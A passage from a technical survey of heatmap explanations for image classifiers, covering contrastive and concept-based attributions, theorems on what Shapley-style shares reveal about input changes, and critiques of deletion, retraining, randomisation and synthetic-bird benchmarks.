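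For methods without a contrastive version, Elisha and colleagues explained the difference between raw scores. To contrast one class with a group, they subtracted the sum of the group's scores from the class's score. Their group of cars has ten classes, so a feature that adds 1 to every car's score gets 1 − 9 = −8 in the contrast between the sports car and the rest. A wheel could seem to be strong evidence against a sports car. Subtracting the group's average instead would give 0.

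The taxonomy remains useful for stating what a heatmap is supposed to explain. However, the experiments do not test its central claim that a map made for one question works poorly for another, because each metric was used only on maps made for its own question. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the five methods even rank in the same order on all four metrics.

### Concepts instead of pixels

Two papers from 2026 explain vision models by contrasts between concepts, such as a type of fur or the presence of water, but they answer different questions. The method in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* erases a minimal set of concepts from the network's internal representation to change the predicted class. This shows what would change the prediction to any other class, without a particular foil. If erasing "harbour" changed the prediction for an image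 of a ship, that would count whether the new label was "truck" or "frog".

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divide the lead of one named class over another. They first approximate the network's activations for a class as combinations of ten recurring patterns, which serve as the concepts. They then apply integrated gradients to the difference between the two scores, with the absence of all ten concepts as the reference. Each concept's share has two parts:

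share of the lead = share of the target's score − share of the foil's score

When "beagle" was compared with "English foxhound", several concepts had large effects on both scores that partly cancelled, which suggests they represent features that hounds share. One concept that was important for "beagle" in general mattered much less for distinguishing it from the foxhound. Another concept favoured the foxhound even though it was extracted from images of beagles. When the comparison was with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more concepts clearly supported "beagle".

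A share of 0 can mean that a concept affects neither class or that it strongly supports both, as pixel 1 does in the example. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the two parts and not only the difference.

Visser and colleagues tested the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing two concepts at a time. Removing concepts chosen with their method shifted the lead more than removing random ones. It also shifted the lead more than removing concepts chosen with an ordinary ranking, especially when the aim was to find evidence for the foil. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes of the shares because the ten patterns only approximate the activations.

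### Choosing the foil

Many of these methods choose the foil automatically, for instance the second most likely class or all the others weighted by probability, but the person reading the heatmap may have a different foil in mind. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) warns about this mismatch and recommends stating the foil. Its example is a biography that a text classifier labels as a dentist's. The features that distinguish a dentist from an accountant differ from those that distinguish a dentist from a surgeon.

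One can also start with a feature and ask which foil it counts against. Jacovi and colleagues did this for a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They removed the information that all the main words of the second sentence also appear in the first, and measured the change in

p_A / (p_A + p_B)

where A is "follows". With "neither" as the foil, this ratio fell by 0.433, but with "contradicts" it fell by only 0.006. The overlap in words therefore helped the network rule out "neither" and hardly affected the choice between the other two. A user who had picked "contradicts" as the foil would have missed it.

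Classifiers assign almost no probability to some foils. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a bull mastiff has 999 possible foils, and *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* reports that most of them give the same heatmap. Whether the foil is a golf ball or a minibus, the map marks the dog's face, as an ordinary heatmap does. The contrast adds nothing in such cases, though a reader might infer from the caption that it does.

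Evidence against an unlikely foil can also make up most of the answer. Suppose a class D has the score −9x₁ − x₂, which is −10 for the image (1, 1). A's lead over D is 17, with shares of 14 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. Evidence against D contributes 10 of the 17 points, and evidence for A only 7. A reader could easily mistake the 14 for strong support for A unless the explanation lists the evidence for A and the evidence against D separately, as Visser and colleagues do.

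Weighting the foils by probability gives D little influence, but it does not show whether any foil's probability was close to A's. If A has a probability of 99.99%, the weights still divide the remaining 0.01% among the foils, and rescaling makes the heatmap look as vivid as one for a close decision. Printing both classes' probabilities next to the map would prevent this misreading.

A foil can be worth asking about even when its probability is low. If a network labels a melanoma as a harmless mole with a probability of 99.9%, a doctor will want to know why the label was not "melanoma". If a third class has most of the remaining 0.1%, the weighted contrast may hardly reflect "melanoma". The difference between the "mole" and "melanoma" scores compares exactly the two classes the doctor asked about, however low the probability of "melanoma" is.

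## What shares can and cannot tell about changes

People often use a heatmap of shares as a guide to how edits would change the score, but whether it is reliable depends on the function and on the size of the change. A large positive share for a rooster's comb does not guarantee that removing the comb would lower the score, or that making it slightly redder would raise it.

### Where shares and changes agree

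If fᵢ is pixel i's term in an additive function, integrated gradients and the Shapley value with reference r both give

shareᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(rᵢ)

Resetting pixel i to rᵢ lowers the score by exactly that pixel's share, and resetting a group of pixels lowers it by the sum of their shares. For the classifier 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ and the image (0, 4, 1), pixels 2 and 3 have shares of 4 and −2 relative to black, so turning both black lowers the score by 2.

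In a linear function like this one, shares can also be used to predict the effects of other changes. Dividing a pixel's share by its distance from the reference gives its weight, and multiplying the weight by a change in the pixel's value gives the effect of that change. Pixel 2 has a weight of 4 / 4 = 1. This method doesn't work for pixel 1, because its value is the same as the reference and its share would be 0 whatever its weight.

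### One share, two directions

If the function is not linear, a share may not even show whether a small increase would raise or lower the score. Compare two functions of a single pixel at x = 1, with 0 as the reference:

g₁(x) = x and g₂(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both functions are 0 at the reference and 1 at the image. There is only one pixel, so completeness forces its share to be 1 in both cases. But raising x to 1.1 raises g₁ to 1.1 and lowers g₂ to 0.88. The share correctly gives the effect of resetting x to 0, which lowers either function by 1. It contains no information about the slope at x = 1.

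Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe how a share could mislead someone who wants a better score. The score is 2 − (x − 1)², and the reference is a population in which x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 has a score of 2, and their x has a share of 2. Since their x is above average and its share is positive, they might try to raise x further, but that would lower their score, because 2 is the maximum.

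### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. They consider a user who knows the shares for an image and wants to infer how the score responds to small changes in one pixel, for example whether it rises or falls as the pixel gets brighter. They make four assumptions:

- The shares satisfy completeness.
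- The method is linear, which here means that if the function is a sum of one-pixel functions, each pixel gets the share it would get from its own function alone.
- At least some of the references differ from the image in this pixel by more than the small changes in question.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the image with straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

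Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values meet the first two conditions. Suppose the user has some rule for turning shares into an answer, "rises" or "falls". Let the sensitivity of the rule be its lowest probability of being right among all networks whose score rises, and its specificity the same for networks whose score falls. (This is the statistical meaning of "sensitivity", not the size of a gradient.) Then

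specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof constructs networks that behave differently near the image but have the same shares. Suppose the score f(x) equals x for pixel values from 0.9 to 1.1, and the image has x = 1. By completeness, the pixel's share relative to 0 is 1 − f(0), and the score near the image does not restrict f(0). Setting f(0) to 0, 1 or 6 gives a share of 1, 0 or −5, and a straight line from 0 to 0.9 completes the function. The same construction works for a score that falls as x increases near the image, such as 2 − x. Any share is therefore compatible with any local behaviour. Linearity extends this to images with many pixels, because one can let the other pixels have no effect.

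When a rising network and a falling one have the same shares, the rule must output "rises" with the same probability h for both. It is then correct with probability h for the rising network and 1 − h for the falling one, and these probabilities sum to 1.

### From the worst case to trained networks

Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case measures, and the networks people train may be better behaved than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average case. They take functions of the form axⁿ − x, draw a from a standard normal distribution, and find that at x = 1 the share and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. However, their proof of this result assumes that the references average 0, an assumption missing from the proposition. With n = 2 and a single reference at 0.8, the signs would differ only about 2% of the time.

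Their experiments used five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then used attribution methods to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would give the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but were close to guessing on images. The experiments therefore give no reason to prefer gradients to shares for predicting the effect of a 10% change to one pixel of a photograph.

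The first task also relied on the rule that a high share is a sign that raising the feature would help, which fails even for linear functions. For example, pixel 1 of the image (0, 4, 1) has a share of −3 relative to grey because it is darker than grey, but raising it would raise the score. For the tables, one of the references for integrated gradients was the average of the data, so many features must have been below it. The other was the minimum of each feature, which can't cause this problem and generally gave better results. Some of the poor performance may therefore be due to the rule rather than the shares. The theorem is unaffected because it covers every rule, including those that account for whether a feature is above or below its reference.

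Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network on altered inputs. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can shift the output by more than 1%, in a network whose output never changes by more than the largest pixel change. They calculate that about 20,000 random edits would detect such an effect with over 90% probability. The number of edits needed could be about a thousand times higher, because the proof doesn't account for effects that occur only in a corner of the tested range. It also grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method works for a watermark in a known position but not for searching a whole photograph.

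### Completeness against local behaviour

Gradients avoid the problem in the theorem because they depend only on the function near the image. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret examine whether a complete map could have this property too.

A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and computes a linear function in each one, with weights w and a constant b. Srinivas and Fleuret define weak dependence as the requirement that a map depend only on the w and b of the image's region, so all images in a region have the same map. This conflicts with completeness in the usual sense, because the score generally varies within a region and constant shares cannot add up to it.

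Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result using a looser kind of completeness, which requires only that the score can be computed from the map and the image together. The gradient meets this requirement in a network without constants, where gradient times input divides the whole score among the pixels. With constants, a region's function of D pixels is defined by D + 1 numbers, but the map holds only D. Unless an artificial encoding packs two numbers into one, at least two different functions must then share a map, and no formula can recover both their scores throughout the region. The conflict also disappears if the reference lies in the same region as the image, because b cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

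Their example is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both pixels are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. The shares are integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline.

| Image | Share of pixel 1 | Share of pixel 2 | Slope for pixel 1 | Slope for pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Pixel 1 has three times the slope of pixel 2 in all three images, but its share is smaller, equal or larger depending on the image. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. It is less counter-intuitive if one reads the shares as describing the whole path from black, because pixel 2 contributed more up to (1, 1) and pixel 1 more after that.

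Srinivas and Fleuret's own method, the full-gradient, keeps the gradient for the pixels and adds a separate contribution for each unit's constant. This satisfies both requirements but produces more numbers than there are pixels. They also combine these numbers into an ordinary heatmap, which they acknowledge can't satisfy both requirements.

### What Shapley values average over

Kumar and colleagues have a further objection to Shapley values, which applies even if the change in question goes all the way to the reference. A pixel's Shapley value is an average over many changes, and resetting that pixel in the actual image is only one of them. This change has a weight of 1/n in an image with n pixels, or one ten-thousandth in a 100 by 100 image. The other changes reset the pixel in images where some of the other pixels have already been reset.

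For a product of d independent inputs that each average 0, this averaging gives every input the same share, f(x)/d, because every partial set of inputs has an expected score of 0. For x₁ × x₂ and the image (1, 10), both shares are 5. But raising pixel 1 by one unit adds 10 to the score, and raising pixel 2 by one adds 1.

A share of 0 can be just as misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of the entry criteria for cancer drug trials, which concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because a criterion is either applied or dropped, while the theorem needs inputs with more than a few possible values. Still, the inference is unsafe. Take the score

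f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂

for the image (1, 1), with black as the reference. Pixel 1 adds 1 to the score if pixel 2 is dark and subtracts 1 if pixel 2 is bright. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, as is its share under integrated gradients. Yet removing it raises the score from 1 to 2.

Two later papers compare Shapley values with minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can get larger values than relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

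An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero share. For example, if the score is the larger of x₁ and x₂, pixel 2 is irrelevant in the image (1, 0) because pixel 1 guarantees a score of 1. Pixel 2 still has a Shapley value of −1/8 relative to the average over all four black-and-white images, because learning that it is dark lowers the expected score when pixel 1 is unknown.

### What the theorems leave open

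A defender of shares can reply that −1/8 correctly answers a question about the average, and that nobody should have expected it to describe an edit. The same reply works for the theorem, which shows that shares do not answer questions about small changes but does not show that they fail to divide the score. But users do try to use shares to answer questions about changes, as the trial study illustrates. Kumar and colleagues also cite a survey of data scientists, many of whom misunderstood what SHAP showed and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

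The theorem doesn't cover every kind of share either. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but do not prove one. They do not discuss relevance propagation, whose basic rule is an exception. In a ReLU network, this rule amounts to gradient times input, so dividing a pixel's share by the pixel's value gives the exact slope, unless the value is 0. The theorem does not apply to this rule, whether or not the network has constants. With constants, the pixel shares are no longer complete. Without them, doubling the brightness of an image always doubles its score, so the class of networks is not rich enough. The positive-weights rule departs from the gradient, and its shares cannot be used to recover the slope in this way.

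Any complete set of shares gives some information about changes, because the shares sum to the effect of replacing the whole image with the reference, whatever the function. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also cites a result that each term of the Shapley value measures how sufficient a feature is relative to a particular set of other features. However, the user sees only the sum of these terms, which loses this detail.

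### From removals back to shares

Inferring shares from the effects of removals is no easier. For two pixels, let the losses be the amounts by which the score falls when each one is removed alone. Their sum exceeds the loss from removing both by

I = f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, r₂) − f(r₁, x₂) + f(r₁, r₂)

This is the interaction between the pixels, and it is 0 if the function is additive. The Shapley value gives each pixel its own loss minus half the interaction. For (x₁ + x₂)³ and the image (5, 1), the losses are 215 and 91, which add up to 306, while the score is 216. The interaction is the difference, 90, so the shares are 215 − 45 = 170 and 91 − 45 = 46, as calculated earlier.

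One can calculate Shapley values by testing every combination of pixels, but not by removing one pixel at a time. Grouping the pixels into 20 regions still leaves about a million combinations. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, a network will recognise a photograph of a bicycle with any one pixel missing, but less easily with a wheel missing. Removing a single pixel therefore lowers the score by close to 0, and rescaling these small drops so that they add up to the score would mostly amplify noise.

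### Shares compared with necessity and sufficiency

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) measured how often features with high shares make a difference to a classification. They distinguish necessity from sufficiency. A feature value is necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the outcome, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it preserves the outcome while other features vary.

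One of their examples is a classifier with three features, each 0 or 1, that outputs "yes" if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. The table shows the values for the input (1, 1, 1), counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The Shapley values are relative to the baseline (0, 0, 0), and the other two rows are fractions of the possible inputs.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
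| Necessity | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sufficiency | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three measures rank feature 1 first. The same shares arise in an example that Kumar and colleagues use against Shapley values, in which a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. They argue that a good explanation would single out the temperature, since neither mutation is necessary, and that dividing credit additively conflicts with this. But the temperature gets four times the share of either mutation, so a reader who looks only at the ranking would also single out the temperature.

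The agreement was much weaker on real data. Mothilal and colleagues searched three datasets of personal data about income and credit for altered inputs that would change the model's prediction. They tested whether features were necessary by letting only those features change, and whether they were sufficient by keeping them fixed and letting the others change. The features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the three datasets, it was easier to change the prediction by altering the other features than by altering any of the top three. This is less surprising if the other features far outnumber those three, because they then offer more ways to change the prediction.

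They also examined a model with over 200 features that predicts whether a hospital will admit a patient. The highest-ranked features were demographic under SHAP, the patient's main complaint under LIME, and triage information under a method based on altered inputs. An analyst who saw only one of these rankings could form quite a different idea of the model from an analyst who saw another.

None of these tests used images, and the results also depend on how one defines the two properties. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that logically equivalent definitions of necessity are no longer equivalent once probabilities are involved, and proposes a framework that allows for several of them.

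### The horse and the tag

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems, tapping out the answers with his hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how Oskar Pfungst found the explanation by having people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know. Hans failed these questions because he had been reading cues in the questioner's posture.

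A modern counterpart is a Fisher-vector classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, as its heatmaps showed. Lapuschkin and colleagues report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that about a fifth of the horse images in the dataset had such a tag. Nobody noticed the problem for almost a decade, although a heatmap can reveal such a fault from a single test image, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

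The heatmap highlighted the tag, and two edits confirmed that the classifier relied on it. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The shares alone did not guarantee either result, but they narrowed an enormous number of possible edits to a few worth trying.

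Removing the tag shows that it was necessary for the classification as a horse in that photograph, and adding it shows that it was sufficient in that picture of a car. The car stood on a green meadow, a likely place for a horse. The classifier did not classify the picture as a horse without the tag, so adding the tag changed the result, but it might not do so for a car in a garage.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then automated the first step by grouping the heatmaps for each class by similarity. For horses, the groups corresponded to a horse with a rider, the tag in upright photographs, the tag in wide ones, and the hurdles of show jumping. The method also revealed a fault in the neural network they had used for comparison. The researchers had padded the photographs at the borders to make them square, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that came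 from the sky. The researchers had missed this when inspecting the heatmaps by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

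## Testing heatmaps by deleting pixels

Removing the copyright tag from a photograph of a horse tested one claim suggested by a heatmap. A deletion test automates this kind of check across thousands of photographs. It removes the parts of each image that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. Researchers have long used such tests to compare heatmaps of shares with heatmaps of sensitivities, although removing pixels answers a contrastive question.

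### The area over the curve

Bach and colleagues first tested heatmaps by flipping pixels in black-and-white images. In 2015, Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs:

1. Divide the image into small square regions and rank them by their values in the heatmap.
2. Fill the highest-ranked region with random colours and run the network again.
3. Fill the next region too, leaving the earlier ones filled, and continue for L steps.
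4. Average the fall in the score over all steps, including step 0, and then over all images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = average over images of 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and k runs from 0 to L. If the heatmap ranks the regions well, the score drops steeply at the start and the area above its curve is large.

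The classifier 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ and the image (0, 4, 1) show how the test treats the two kinds of heatmap. In this table, deleting a pixel means setting it to 0.

| Ranking | Order of deletion | Score at each step | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| By share | 2, 1, 3 | 2, −2, −2, 0 | 2.5 |
| By squared sensitivity | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 4, 0 | 0 |
| Random | Average of all orders | 2, 1.33, 0.67, 0 | 1 |

The sensitivities do worse than a random order, although they describe the effects of small changes exactly. They rank pixel 1 highest, so the test deletes it first, which has no effect because that pixel is already 0. A test that raised the top-ranked pixel by 0.1 would favour the sensitivities, since this adds 0.3 to the score for pixel 1 but only 0.1 for pixel 2.

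An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good heatmap makes the score rise quickly. It can disagree with the deletion test because it rewards finding pixels that are sufficient for a high score, while deletion rewards finding pixels that are necessary for one. Suppose the score is the larger of x₁ and x₂, a third pixel has no effect, and all three pixels have the value 1. The order 1, 3, 2 does as well as possible on insertion, because pixel 1 alone restores the full score. It does badly on deletion, because the score stays at 1 until the last pixel is deleted.

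### Relevance propagation against gradients

Samek and colleagues compared relevance propagation with gradient heatmaps and with deconvolution, a method by Zeiler and Fergus that passes signals backwards through the network and discards negative ones at each unit. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, which is part of ImageNet, and the scene collections SUN397 and MIT Places. One network classified the images from both scene collections, and another classified the ImageNet images. Each step replaced a region of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, so 100 steps replaced 15.7% of the image. They repeated the procedure ten times to account for the randomness.

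They plotted the scores as curves relative to a random ordering. Relevance propagation had the largest AOPC on all three collections, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution came second and also clearly beat the random ordering. Gradients came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than random.

On MIT Places, the same network's gradients beat the random ordering, at least in the early steps. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The network was trained on MIT Places, so its training had not properly shaped the function around the SUN397 images, and gradients describe only the function's local behavior around each image.

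They also compared file sizes, reasoning that a good heatmap should contain little noise and therefore compress well. On ILSVRC2012, PNG files averaged 154 KB for relevance propagation, 164 KB for deconvolution and 177 KB for gradients. This is weak evidence of quality, since a blank heatmap would compress better than any of them.

### What the ranking of methods shows

In 2016, Samek and colleagues wrote that these results "clearly show that LRP provides better explanations than sensitivity analysis". The experiment supports the narrower claim that regions with high relevance are better candidates for deletion than regions with high gradients, at least when random colours replace them. This is useful to a developer deciding which edits to try first. But the test measures the effects of large changes, which answer a contrastive question, and it evaluates LRP's shares by how well they rank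 those effects. It does not show that the decompositional question is the better one, or that gradients are inaccurate for small changes.

Samek and colleagues had partly conceded this in 2015, when they said that gradients scored low because sensitivity analysis answers a different question. They also pointed out that a tiny change to a whole image can alter its class, but only if it moves the pixels in a particular direction. They instead tested for regions where almost any replacement would lower the classifier's score.

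They argued that the test gives relevance propagation no artificial advantage, because the test does not assume conservation. They are right, but for the same reason the test cannot check whether the shares add up to the score. AOPC depends only on the order of the shares, so shares of 4, 0 and −2 get the same AOPC as 400, 1 and −1. A high AOPC therefore does not confirm that a rooster's comb supplied 40% of the score.

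For an additive function, ranking pixels by share gives the highest possible AOPC if deleted pixels are set to the same reference values used to compute the shares. If deletion sets each pixel to 1 instead of 0, the earlier ranking by shares relative to black gets an AOPC of 0.75, while a ranking by shares relative to the grey image (1, 1, 1) gets 1.5. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeats the criticism that such tests favour methods that internally use the same baseline as the test.

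### Retraining after deletion

Random patches, like the grey squares discussed earlier, are also unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the score need not mean that the image has lost information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there.

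Their remedy is called remove and retrain (ROAR). They computed heatmaps for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels, and trained five new networks on each modified dataset. The better the heatmaps, the less accurate the new networks should be.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, deleting features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put all the useless ones first, still lowered accuracy quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all twelve useless features had been deleted.

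On ImageNet and two smaller datasets of food and birds, three basic methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than a random choice of pixels, as did ordinary SmoothGrad. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Methods that measure sensitivities and methods that assign shares thus both failed, and the gap between the best and worst of the three basic methods was only 3.62 percentage points on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed. Hooker and colleagues did not test relevance propagation, so their results do not show whether its lead from 2015 would hold after retraining.

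### A test of a different network

Retraining deals with the strangeness of the altered images, but the heatmaps describe the original network, while accuracy is measured on the retrained ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been unimportant, or other pixels may have held the same information.

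That second possibility can make a correct heatmap fail the test. Suppose two pixels have the same value in every image, and the original network uses only pixel 1. The correct sensitivities and the correct shares then both mark only pixel 1. After pixel 1 is deleted, a new network can learn to use pixel 2 and be just as accurate, so the heatmap appears worthless.

*GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR more as an indicator of which features matter in the dataset than as a measurement of a particular network. The new networks may also have cues that the old one lacked, such as the positions of the missing pixels, which *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* mentions. For instance, if a heatmap covers a bird exactly, deleting the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. ROAR measures how much information about the label disappears with the deleted pixels, so strictly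 speaking it doesn't test answers to either question about the original network.

The shape of the deleted area also matters. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM and another method slightly beat its own method on ROAR, and suggested that their smoother heatmaps might be the reason. Smoothing the heatmaps from its method removed the difference.

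Song, Cha and Seo tested this systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, presented at a workshop in 2026). They blurred finished heatmaps without using the network or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the network. Blurring still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. On ROAD, a later variant that removes pixels differently, it improved the result in 78 of 81.

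The tests may still be right to reward blurring, because a noisy heatmap may rank regions more accurately once neighbouring errors have averaged out, even though it contains no new information. Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence against the tests. They deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Neither pattern depends on the network, yet accuracy after retraining was 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with rectangles. Methods that mark compact areas can therefore do well on ROAR for reasons unrelated to the network.

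### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps by changing the network instead of the images. They noticed that some heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained network, and proposed two checks. The first, which Sixt and colleagues later used on relevance propagation, replaces the network's weights with random ones, usually layer by layer. The second compares a network's heatmaps with those of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. A heatmap that hardly changes in these checks cannot help anyone find faults in what the network has learned.

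Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed the first check on every network because its heatmaps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Their heatmaps still looked like the original object after several layers were randomized, but the signs changed so much that the signed rankings soon had no correlation with the original ones.

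In the three-pixel classifier, the shares for the image (0, 4, 1) are 0, 4 and −2. With the random weights −1, −2 and 5, they become 0, −8 and 5. Pixel 1 has a share of 0 whatever the weights, because its value is the same as the reference. In an image of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel likewise keeps a share of 0, so the outline of the digit remains visible. A comparison that ignores signs therefore gives the shares a worse score because of these zeros, even though the zeros are correct.

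The checks grade neither question. They test a condition that an answer to either must meet, which is that it depends on the network.

Binder and other developers of relevance propagation responded in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. In their experiments on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation did badly on the randomisation check. But when the researchers blurred the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image, the same two methods clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The researchers offer two explanations for this, besides the argument that irrelevant features tend to stay irrelevant after randomisation.

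The randomisation test favours noisy heatmaps, because the usual measure of similarity is close to zero for any two unrelated noisy pictures. A method that produced pure noise would get an almost perfect result, and gradients in deep networks pass partly because they are noisy. The test may also penalise faithful heatmaps, because randomisation may not change the network much. Some networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unaltered. When Binder and his co-authors randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too.

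The paper concludes that the check can show whether a heatmap responds to randomisation but should not be used to rank methods that pass. The noise argument justifies this conclusion well. Guided backpropagation still fails under either explanation, though, because its heatmaps stayed the same even when every layer was random. The paper also acknowledges that deletion tests are imperfect.

The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. The original check is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of transformer and took the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its heatmaps show what the model responds to. Low similarity is weaker evidence than this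 suggests, because noise would also have produced it.

### Comparing changes in the score with changes in the heatmap

Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025) proposes a measure based on the idea that whatever strongly affects the prediction should also strongly affect the heatmap. The method divides an image into patches of about 50 pixels and covers random selections of them 5,000 times. It records how much each patch affects the prediction and the heatmap, then calculates the correlation between the two effects. A second version switches off groups of the network's weights instead of covering patches.

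This measure suits shares better than sensitivities. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same for every image, so covering patches can change the prediction a lot without changing the gradient heatmap. Tan's measure would treat this as a lack of consistency, although the gradient is a perfect answer to the question about small changes. The shares do change, since a pixel set to its reference value no longer has a share. However, a high correlation shows only that the shares vary with the prediction, not that they are correct.

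### Birds with removable parts

None of these tests compares a heatmap with a known correct answer. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) tried to provide one using computer-generated birds. Each of the 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The program can redraw any bird without its beak, leaving no grey patch. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so the network being explained doesn't need retraining to handle such pictures.

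One of their tests adds up the heatmap's values within each part, removes the parts one at a time, and checks whether the sums correlate with the resulting drops in the class score. Another checks whether the heatmap marks a set of parts that is enough to identify the species. The program's records show which sets are enough, but not which of them the network uses, so the test assumes that an accurate network relies on at least one.

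In the first test, Hesse and colleagues define the ground-truth importance of a part as the effect of removing it, so the test evaluates answers to the contrastive question. They acknowledge that this treats each part as if it acted alone. If a network can recognise a species by either its beak or its tail, removing only one has no effect. The "true" importance of each is then 0, and a heatmap that gives each half the score is wrong by this standard.

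A drawing program cannot supply each pixel's true share of the network's output in the same way. Unless the network is additive, the test's designer would first have to choose a rule for dividing the output among the pixels.

FunnyBirds is still in use. In August 2026, You reported that DECAF beat the general-purpose methods it was compared with on both FunnyBirds and ImageNet. DECAF measures responses to changes, so it had an advantage on a benchmark that does the same.

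### Predicting what the network will answer

A heatmap can do well on all these tests and still be of no use to the person reading it. Colin and colleagues therefore tested 1,150 people recruited online. The participants first studied images together with a network's answers. Some also saw heatmaps, while a control group saw maps of visually striking areas that did not depend on the network. The participants then predicted the network's answers for new images without heatmaps.

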